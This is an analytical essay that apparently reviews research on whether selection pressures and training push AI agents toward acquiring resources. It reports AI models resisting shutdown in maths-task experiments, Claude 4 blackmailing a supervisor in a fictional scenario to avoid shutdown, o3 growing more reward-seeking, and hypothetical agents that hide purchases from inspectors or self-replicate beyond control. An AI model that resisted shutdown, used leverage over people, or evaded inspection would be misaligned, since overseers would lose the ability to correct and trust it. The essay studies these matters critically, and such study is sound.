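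Hendrycks cites the Price equation as a formal justification for his three conditions. The equation does justify applying the idea of selection to software. But it is true by definition, whatever happens to the population, and *Price's equation made clear* emphasises that it doesn't predict how the population will change. It would be just as true if acquisitive agents were dying out. His forecast that selfish agents will spread needs evidence that the covariance between selfishness and fitness will be positive.

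### What makes acquisitive agents spread

If we know the current mix of agents and their copying rates, and those rates stay the same, we can predict which way the shares will move and how fast. We also assume that an agent's copying rate doesn't depend on luck or on how many of its rivals are acquisitive. The prediction can change if either assumption is wrong.

The calculation doesn't require acquisitive agents to have any motive, so we can't infer from their growing share of the population that they would resist a spending limit or look for a way around it.

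Overreaching itself does not have to be useful either. Suppose operators select agents only for speed, and fast agents leave 1.5 copies while slow ones leave 1. If 80% of acquisitive agents are fast but only 20% of frugal agents are, acquisitive agents leave 1.4 copies on average and frugal agents leave 1.1. The acquisitive share rises from 10% to about 12% in one cycle, although no operator has chosen an agent for its purchases. If both groups had the same proportion of fast agents, the share would stay at 10%.

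Selection favors frugal agents instead if buyers object strongly enough to the cost. Suppose buyers start checking their bills and reject half of the copies that acquisitive agents would otherwise leave. An acquisitive agent then leaves 0.75 copies, while a frugal agent leaves 1. The acquisitive share falls from 10% to 7.7% after one cycle and to 2.6% after five. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and no retraining, the selection term of the Price equation changes from +0.03 to about −0.016. Selection favors neither type when buyers reject a third of the acquisitive copies, since two-thirds of 1.5 is 1.

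Selection has also followed market incentives in experiments with real language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that agents' use of tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, fell in a market that charged for each token and rose in one that rewarded accuracy.

Expense counts against an acquisitive agent only if the people choosing agents have to pay it. An agent that rents too many servers costs its owner money. If the agent instead takes computing power from other people's machines, the owner gets faster work at someone else's expense. Buyers who cared only about price and speed would then favour the more harmful agent. Whether selection favours acquisitive agents therefore depends not just on how expensive they are, but on who pays and whether that person has any say in which agents operators copy.

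### Breeding or evolution in the wild?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. They object that dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness in many kinds of dog. Breeders made these dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing.

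Biologists commonly call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and *feral* when it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems meet this definition of domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. They say he uses the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, but then expects the selfish traits that typically come from *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives.

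They add that AI development also differs from typical biological evolution because engineers make large, planned changes, while evolution works mostly through small variations. Developers also borrow ideas from competing products, which mixes lineages and somewhat weakens selection. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of retention, and both descriptions seem reasonable. In terms of the Price equation, if the developers of a frugal agent copy a rival's spending habits into their next version, the change happens within a lineage. Acquisitive behaviour can spread this way even if acquisitive agents leave no more copies than frugal ones.

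The objection about definitions is good, but domestication doesn't guarantee a negative covariance. In our example, operators make every copying decision, and acquisitive agents still take over because the operators choose fast agents and ignore the bills. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, and that competition can produce results nobody intended.

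They reply that competition has sometimes made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. These examples show that a competitive market can select for safety when customers care about accidents and regulators or courts impose penalties. The examples are less reassuring about harms that buyers never see or pay for.

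#### Selecting for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels similarly distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites appeared in Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

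Müller and colleagues think breeding itself could lead to a loss of control. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easily people can control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make the systems harder to control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that developers have selected chess computers for ability for decades without the programs becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one narrow field can grow without loss of control. It doesn't tell us much about agents that can write software and use the internet, because the skills that make those agents useful could also help them get around restrictions.

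In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. That is true, but the history of breeding partly supports his opponents. Boudry and Friederich mention crops that unexpectedly turned poisonous, as potato varieties often did.

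#### Many breeders

Anyone can modify and copy a model whose trained parameters are public. Müller and colleagues argue that with so many independent selectors, the process resembles an ecology more than a farm. Companies may select for docility, while platforms that use their models select for engagement and attackers select for the ability to do damage.

Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals without a central plan. He argues that breeders with different tastes should produce different kinds of AI, making it less likely that all of them will become selfish. When people do breed harmful systems, he attributes the harm to human intentions, as with addictive cigarettes.

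That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but blame doesn't affect a forecast of how common acquisitive agents will be. If many careless buyers reward the same trait, it will spread whether or not we call the process blind. Boudry's point about different tastes matters more here because it gives a reason to expect buyers to favor different traits. It fails if nearly all of them want faster work and few of them bear the loss of what the agent takes.

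#### Escape from control

The sharpest disagreement is about how close AI is to evolving without human control. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step in that direction. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He seems right on that point, because the system automates much of the breeding but its designers still decide what counts as success.

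Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Self-copying agents could still make an ecosystem scenario possible if the copies varied in ways that their own copies inherited and some spread faster than others.

Imperfect control could make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares attempts to control AI reproduction to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 5 of our 100 acquisitive agents can hide their purchases. Before each round of copying, inspectors remove 90% of the acquisitive agents that can't hide and none of those that can. Each survivor then leaves an average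 of 1.5 copies. The inspections appear to work at first, as the number of acquisitive agents falls from 100 to about 13 in two cycles. But the number then rises, reaching about 128 after eight cycles, and almost all of those agents can hide their purchases.

Boudry accepts that agents that reproduced in the wild would be hard to eliminate, and he thinks such a release will probably happen eventually. But he expects an arms race, not a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He also expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the escaped ones. How well that works would depend on how quickly the defenders improved, which we can't infer from the comparison with viruses.

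He also doubts that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's false markings help its genes spread, but he says that how well a deployed model deceives has no effect on its future copying. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that AI companies select against deception by retraining models that show it. If companies keep the models that appear honest, a model's chance of becoming the basis for the next version does depend on appearances, and deception they fail to notice could survive, though this would not show that the model wanted to survive.

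The institute's summary also warns that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, because AI systems and people share resources. This could happen even if no agent were acquisitive. If 1,000 agents doubled in number every month and each used only the one server its task required, they would occupy more than a million servers after ten months. In practice, a shortage of servers or money might stop them much earlier.

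Boudry and his opponents agree that nobody should release self-replicating agents into the wild. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For resource acquisition, a regulator could start by recording who authorised each new copy of an agent and whether agents that take more resources leave more copies.

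## What can either argument say about a system that was trained?

Developers train an AI system by starting with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them until the system behaves more as they want. Much of this happens through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because developers don't pick the model's goals at random, the argument from goals needs a premise about which goals the model is likely to learn. A single training run also contains no rival agents for customers to choose between, so the argument from selection applies only if the run contains something else that selection can act on.

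### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to supply the premise about goals. They accept that the 2021 theorems don't imply that a trained agent will seek power, because the agent may not learn to pursue its training reward and because training pushes its goals towards what people want. But an agent meets only some situations during training, so several goals may be equally consistent with how it behaved there.

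In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent that pursues the coin behaves just like one that heads for the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these functions, and that each is equally likely. Functions in the set can differ in the rewards they give to states the agent never visited. If we shuffle those rewards, the resulting function is still in the set, so we can apply Turner and Tadepalli's retargeting argument to the unvisited states alone.

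Suppose the agent reaches a new state from which it can either shut down or move on to A, B or C, and it never visited any of these four states in training. It can return to A, B and C any number of times. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, B or C turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least 3/4 of the compatible goals, or n/(n + 1) if there are n states like A, B and C instead of three.

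This resembles the fork, but Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown differently. An agent that shuts down here collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas at the fork it collected that reward forever. If γ is 0.95 and the agent can stay in A, B or C at every step, staying is worth 20 times the state's reward. The agent therefore continues in all 24 arrangements of the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1. Even when shutdown is worth 10, the agent can get 120 by staying in the state worth 6.

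If all four rewards are negative, the result reverses. Staying anywhere gives the agent −20 or less and shutting down gives it −10 or more, so it shuts down in all 24 arrangements. An agent that had learned to dislike continuing to run after being asked to stop might have rewards like these. Krakovna and Kramar exclude such cases by assuming that no reward is negative, and in this small example that assumption matters more than the number of states.

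They list five other simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random pick from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- γ is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

They present the list as an agenda for future work, including work on how likely each assumption is to hold.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of a random pick. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You have never been in this situation before, but you will probably walk away instead of stealing the snake, because what you have learned about theft and snakes carries over. Thorstad argues that current AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He allows that models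 sometimes go wrong in unfamiliar situations and that developers may give them too little experience of shutdown requests, but he points out that the theorem provides no evidence about either problem.

He is probably right that the pick isn't random. But an uneven pick can also favour the wrong goal, as seems to have happened in CoinRun. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour in those environments. If so, a developer might learn more by asking which features were salient in training than by counting the goals that fit the agent's training.

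Whether a trained agent is likely to shut down depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, as well as on how many goals favour shutdown. Suppose 18 of 24 compatible goals favour continuing and 6 favour shutdown. If training is 12 times as likely to produce each of the 6 as each of the 18, the agent will shut down with probability 72/90, or 80%. If training is instead 12 times as likely to produce each of the 18 as each of the 6, the agent will continue with probability 216/222, or about 97%.

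Even if training picked a model at random, the chance that one training run produces a shutdown-avoiding model would be 3/4. We could not infer from this that 750 of our 1,000 deployed agents will avoid shutdown. If all 1,000 are copies of one trained model, the pick happens only once, so in the same new situation either all of them would avoid shutdown or none would.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect training to favour dangerous systems. If a model already has misaligned goals and predicts that supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training and earn high reward, which reinforces the misaligned goals behind that behaviour. When the model later detects that training has ended, it will seek power more directly. This argument doesn't assume that training selects systems at random, but it does require the misaligned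 goals and the ability to reason about supervisors to appear early enough for training to reinforce them.

### What Turner gave up

Krakovna and Kramar's agent still behaves optimally for some goal. Turner has since stopped treating optimal policies as a guide to real systems. In an early exchange about the theorems, a critic objected that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that we can make useful predictions without knowing it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to play StarCraft perfectly can still be confident that a StarCraft program won't take over the world. The critic also suggested that learned goals might look nothing like reward functions. Networks might learn rules of conduct well but learn to plan towards outcomes badly. If so, training on almost any reward function would not produce the predicted drives.

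Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified problem worth solving first. If most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a reasonably intelligent agent should be able to notice this without being perfect. In a note later added to the exchange, Turner admitted being "very wrong to disagree" and said the mistake had made the work much less useful.

Turner thinks the theorems are still relevant to goals inside a system. Some trained systems might represent possible outcomes in their own terms, rank them, and plan towards the ones they rank highest. For such a system, we could count the ways of rearranging its own ranking, whatever reward its developers used.

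This claim is much narrower, and it is harder to apply. Researchers would first have to show that the system plans in this way, then find out which outcomes it distinguishes. If agent 412 represented only two outcomes, "job finished" and "job not finished", it could rank them in only two ways, however many states an outside observer could list. If it ranked "job finished" higher, it would buy extra computing power if that helped to finish the job, and we could learn this without any theorem by checking whether the extra power helps.

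### Training as selection among outputs

The selection argument can apply to a single model if we change what counts as a member of the population. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat each pair of a prompt and a possible answer as a member. A pair is common if the model is likely to give that answer to that prompt. Each training update makes some pairs more common and others less common.

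They write ω for a pair's probability after an update divided by its probability before. It plays the part that the number of copies played for agents. The average of ω is always 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update. If s scores each pair for some trait, such as flattery, the Price equation becomes:

Change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The second term is zero for any trait we can judge from the prompt and answer alone. A flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For such traits, selection among outputs accounts for the whole change.

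Suppose developers are training agent 412 on one task with a grader that rewards it only for finishing on time. At first the agent overreaches one time in five. A single update makes every on-time response 20% more likely and every late response 20% less likely.

| Response | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaches, finishes on time | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.192 |
| Overreaches, finishes late | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
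| Buys what it needs, finishes on time | 0.34 | 1.2 | 0.408 |
| Buys what it needs, finishes late | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.368 |

The probability of overreaching rises from 0.20 to 0.224, although purchases play no part in the grading. The covariance of 0.024 accounts for the whole rise. It is positive because 80% of the overreaching responses were on time, compared with about 43% of the others.

If later updates also treat all on-time responses alike, the probability of overreaching will approach 0.16/0.50, or 32%. It will level off there because almost every response will be on time, so the reward will no longer distinguish between the two kinds of purchase. Selection for speed therefore makes this agent more acquisitive without making it overreach every time.

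Soubki and colleagues call a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't target it but training still makes it more or less common. They first simulated the effect with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's hidden quality, and the trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but selection could not change how common it was if no answer showed it.

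#### The hint experiment

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds. Each run had 100 updates and used 1,600 questions, with eight responses per question.

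The test of whether the model was following the hints used 512 separate questions and gave only wrong hints. It compared how often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. By the end of training, models that had seen hints that were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect.

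The pattern makes sense because, on questions with four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time helps a model that is bad at arithmetic. The model learned to rely on the useful hints and kept doing so when they were wrong.

In Krakovna and Kramar's argument, the agent learns a goal that makes its training behaviour optimal. The hint-following result fits poorly with this. A model that follows hints that are right half the time will get about half of its training questions wrong. It would do better by learning arithmetic, yet training still made hint-following almost universal. So training can favour a strategy that isn't the best one. It may be enough that the model finds the strategy early and that the strategy works better than what the model was doing before.

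The estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means that the hint completely determines the answer. A close match was expected, because the equation is true by definition and the only errors come from sampling. The researchers need the updated model to calculate ω, so they can't use the equation to forecast the effects of later training, and they describe it as a form of accounting. The experiment did find that the hints came to dominate the model's answers in some conditions, which no one could have predicted from the equation alone.

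The researchers found similar results for traits inside a model. In a second model, with 2 billion parameters, they tracked 15 internal features during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and features associated with wrong answers generally became less active. The researchers froze the layers they were measuring so that each feature's meaning stayed fixed. They note that developers may find freezing layers impractical in ordinary training, and without it the second term of the equation would no longer be zero.

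Following a bad hint is very different from gathering resources, but the experiment shows how a developer could produce an acquisitive agent without rewarding acquisition. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, which for agent 412 could mean penalizing it for unused computing power. This helps only with traits the developer has thought to measure.

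#### One change at two levels

Retraining counted as change within lineages when the members of the population were agents, but it counts as selection now that the members are outputs. Both descriptions are correct. If all 1,000 deployed agents run on the model in the table and receive the same update, the average probability of overreaching rises by 0.024. That rise is entirely due to selection if the population is made up of outputs, but not at all if it is made up of agents, because no agent left more copies than another.

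The same number is also an individual-level prediction, since agent 412 now has a 22.4% chance of overreaching on this task instead of 20%. A model's policy is a set of probabilities over outputs, so how common an output is among the model's possible answers is also how likely the model is to produce it. A selection argument can therefore predict an individual's behavior here, whereas we couldn't tell from the spread of acquisitive agents through a market whether agent 412 was one of them. This inference holds only for the system whose outputs we are counting, and only for prompts like the ones we used.

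### Which motives does training favour?

Two AI systems can give the same answers for different reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Some alignment researchers try to predict the reasons with the *behavioural selection model*. In this model, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced, but the final result also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with. Researchers who use the model treat a motivation as a compact way of predicting what an AI will do, so they don't have to assume that any part of the network looks like a motivation.

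A hypothetical model acts on one of three motives, with initial shares of 90% for doing what the user meant, 9% for pleasing the grader and 1% for gaining influence after training. If all three lead to equally good scores, training leaves these shares unchanged, however long it lasts. If the grader instead makes occasional mistakes that only a model trying to please it will exploit, and each update therefore multiplies the odds of that motive relative to the others by 1.02, its share rises from 9% to about 42% after 100 updates and about 84% after 200. The ratio between the shares for helping the user and gaining influence stays at 90 to 1, because those two motives still score equally well.

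Training selects for any motive that leads to the scored behaviour, whether or not that motive is acquisitive. When several motives do this equally well, the outcome depends on their starting shares. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Krakovna and Kramar's random pick amounts to assuming equal starting shares for every compatible goal. The behavioural selection model does not specify the shares, which is more realistic but means that someone has to measure them.

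A developer can also try to change which motive training strengthens. With *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, hoping this will strengthen obedience to instructions instead of a general desire for reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that it might strengthen the desire for reward anyway, and that researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

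Variety in training may also matter, because a trick that works in one game gets reinforced only in that game, while reasoning about what the grader wants is useful almost everywhere. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely this reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before it dominates. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in diversity. The effect depends on lessons from one environment carrying over to others, and whether that happens in a real model is an empirical question.

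Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It expresses the training pressures responsible as quantities, so that people can test their verbal arguments about reward-seeking or scheming against measurements. Van der Weij and colleagues have checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. They consider it crucial to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

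Knowing the source of a pressure would help the developers of agent 412. The covariance of 0.024 shows that overreaching and finishing on time go together, but not why. The extra computing power may speed up the work, or the agent may happen to overreach mostly on attempts that were already going well. In the first case, the agent has a use for the extra power and might acquire more if the deadlines got tighter. In the second, the habit is an accident that different training examples might remove.

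### What researchers have measured in single models

The following experiments come closest to measuring resource acquisition, but they studied pleasing graders and resisting shutdown. None tested how much computing power or money a model would gather if it could.

#### Reward-seeking

A model that seeks its grader's approval is hard to tell apart from one that pursues what its developers intended, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about the grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

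The researchers made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They used training instead of putting the claims in a prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise of honesty.

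| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later in the run tended to follow the coding style the grader supposedly preferred over the style users or developers preferred, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during the run.

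This is good evidence about one lineage. It fits the prediction that reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking, but a reward-seeker doesn't necessarily seek resources. It may overspend if it believes graders care about speed and ignore costs, and spend less if it believes they check the bills. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as gaining influence later. The second is closer to the traditional worry about resources, but their measurement doesn't tell the two apart.

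The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but we shouldn't assume that any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning has become a reward-seeker.

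#### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of whether models resist shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

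A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt made it clear that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models may have resisted shutdown at those high rates simply because it would have interrupted a set of problems that the researchers had asked them to finish, even though the behaviour looks like what Omohundro predicted. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. Resistance aimed at survival should have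 increased in that case, so the follow-up suggests that many of the original refusals came from unclear instructions.

For an operator, a model that keeps running after a warning is a problem whatever its motive. But these models only carried on with a few maths problems, gaining nothing they could use later and taking no resources from anyone else. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with a purchasing account would overreach, and they come from a single task in which clearer instructions made a large difference.

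#### Blackmail

In another experiment that Thorstad discusses, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Using a secret it had found in this way looks more like planning than answering another maths question does. But the researchers had written the emails, and a model that uses leverage they supplied may not look for leverage in ordinary work.

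Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, studied the same behaviour in a version of Gemini that had gone through only *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, they found that the tendency to blackmail came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not.

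Neither bridge would have predicted this from the new model's own rewards, because in supervised fine-tuning no grader chooses among the model's attempts. In the behavioural selection model, it is part of the starting shares, which one model can evidently pass to another. If agent 412 overreached, its developers would have to check both which model wrote its training examples and what its grader rewarded.

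## Can a trend in the population tell us what one system will do or want?

For a single model, the frequency of an output among its possible answers is also the probability that the model gives it. This doesn't carry over to a market, which contains many separate systems. An owner who learns that acquisitive agents are becoming more common still has to work out what that means for their own agent. The best-known warning about inferring from a population to an individual comes from a sociologist who worked with census data.

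### Robinson and the 1930 census

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compares two kinds of correlation in the 1930 US census. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and is positive when two things tend to occur together and negative when one tends to occur without the other. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. The correlation across persons between being foreign-born and being illiterate was therefore positive, at +0.118.

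Robinson then treated each state as a single data point and correlated the percentage of residents who were foreign-born with the percentage who were illiterate. Across the 48 states the correlation was −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions it was −0.619. Researchers found in 2011 that he had used the wrong state-level data, but the corrected figure for the states, −0.46, is still negative.

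Immigrants tended to settle in states where natives were more literate, so those states had low illiteracy even though the immigrants raised it slightly. Someone who saw only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely than natives to be able to read.

The state figures can't show how many Black residents were illiterate because they give only totals. For example, the census recorded 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over in New England and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals would fit any number of illiterate Black residents from none to 76,000, and the actual number was 4,000.

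Group figures can also overstate the strength of a correlation even when they get its direction right. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, at a time when Black Americans had much worse access to education. It was 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. Robinson showed that merging small areas into larger ones tends to strengthen the correlation, even though the people are the same.

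He concluded that researchers could not substitute correlations between groups for correlations between individuals. Many had been doing so in studies of crime, voting and birth rates because they had no data on individuals. Since then, as *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) recounts, statisticians have developed many methods for drawing valid conclusions from group data. Economists face the same problem when they have only regional totals for purchases. A regulator of AI agents would face it too if companies reported totals and kept each customer's records private.

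### Two markets

Suppose 200 agents work in two markets, 100 in each. At the end of the month, each agent has some credit left. Acquisitive agents have spent part of their credit on computing power they didn't need.

| | Acquisitive agents | Frugal agents | Average credit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 60, with 40 units each | 40, with 60 units each | 48 |
| Market B | 40, with 20 units each | 60, with 40 units each | 32 |
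| Both markets | 100, with 32 units on average | 100, with 48 units on average | 40 |

In both market A and market B, an acquisitive agent has 20 units of credit less than a frugal one. Across the two markets, acquisitive agents average 32 units and frugal agents average 48. A regulator who receives only the market totals could easily conclude the opposite, because market A has both a larger share of acquisitive agents than market B (60% against 40%) and more credit per agent (48 units against 32).

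This could happen if market A's customers paid more for every job and were too busy to check their bills. The high pay would make all its agents richer, and the lax checking would let more of the acquisitive agents stay in service. The customers' habits would produce the correlation between markets, just as the immigrants' choice of where to live produced the correlation between states.

We can use the covariance from the Price equation to see how much the regulator is missing. Let z be 1 for an acquisitive agent and 0 for a frugal one. Across all 200 agents, the covariance between z and credit is −4, which is the sum of two parts:

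- **Between markets: +0.8.** Market A's acquisitive share is 0.1 above the overall share, and its average credit is 8 units above the overall average. Multiplying these gives 0.8. Market B is below both averages by the same amounts, which also gives 0.8.
- **Within markets: −4.8.** In market A, the average of z times credit is 0.6 × 40 = 24, and the product of the two averages is 0.6 × 48 = 28.8. The difference is −4.8, and market B gives the same result.

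The regulator can calculate the +0.8 from the totals but cannot calculate the −4.8. Robinson derived an equation of the same kind, in which the correlation between groups depends on the correlation across all individuals, the average correlation within groups, and how much the groups differ.

The mistake would also make a forecast wrong. Suppose operators copy agents in proportion to their remaining credit. Acquisitive agents hold only 3,200 of the 8,000 units, so their share of the population would fall from 50% to 40% in one cycle. The regulator would expect it to rise, since acquisitiveness seems to go with wealth.

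### Three different mistakes

People use the name "ecological fallacy" for at least three mistakes. The regulator made the one Robinson described, which is to treat a correlation between groups as a correlation between individuals. Records of individual agents would correct it.

Another mistake is to assume that every member of a group matches the group's average, or is changing as the average changes. Logicians call this the fallacy of division. Suppose that 10 agents out of 100 each buy 110 units of unnecessary computing power and the other 90 buy none. The average is 11 units per agent, but no agent buys 11 units. If operators then replace ten of the agents that buy none with copies of those that buy 110, the average doubles to 22, even though no agent has started buying more. To find out whether any agent has changed, we would have to follow the same agents over time.

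The spread of acquisitive agents is also not enough to show that these agents want resources or want to spread, though people draw that conclusion. Even a complete record of every agent's purchases might not show what the agents want, because agents with different aims can make the same purchases.

### Sober's classroom

Philosophers disagree about whether selection can explain an individual's traits, and Elliott Sober argued that it cannot. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. Because the entry test keeps out children who can't read but doesn't teach anyone to read, it explains why the room contains only children who can read, but not why any particular child can. To explain that, we would have to look at the child's own history, including parents and teachers.

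Sober argued that natural selection, like the entry test, explains the make-up of a population but not why one organism has the traits it has. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, stresses that this claim is specifically about why an individual has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". Helgeson argues that a prominent critic, Bence Nanay, did not address that claim.

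The exact wording of a question matters for AI agents too. Suppose a customer asks why agent 412, which handles its account, is acquisitive. If the customer means "why did we end up with an acquisitive agent and not a frugal one?", a good answer is that operators have been copying acquisitive agents because they are fast. If the customer means "why does agent 412 overbuy, when it might not have?", the explanation has to come from agent 412's training and instructions.

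Karen Neander replied that the classroom is a poor model of natural selection because it involves only one test. In nature, selection is cumulative. The survivors of one round produce the variants for the next, so selection affects which new variants are likely to arise.

Suppose each copy of an acquisitive agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental change that makes it hide its purchases, and copies of frugal agents never have this change. If operators make 10 copies of acquisitive agents in a cycle, the chance that at least one hides its purchases is about 1%. Once selection has made acquisitive agents common and operators make 1,000 copies of them in a cycle, the chance is about 63%. Selection for speed has then made a new kind of agent more likely to appear, although nobody selected for hiding.

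This effect could be stronger in AI than in biology. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AI systems design their own successors. DNA mutations are random, but Harris expects AI systems to direct the changes they make. A successful system would then influence later generations through its design choices as well as its numbers.

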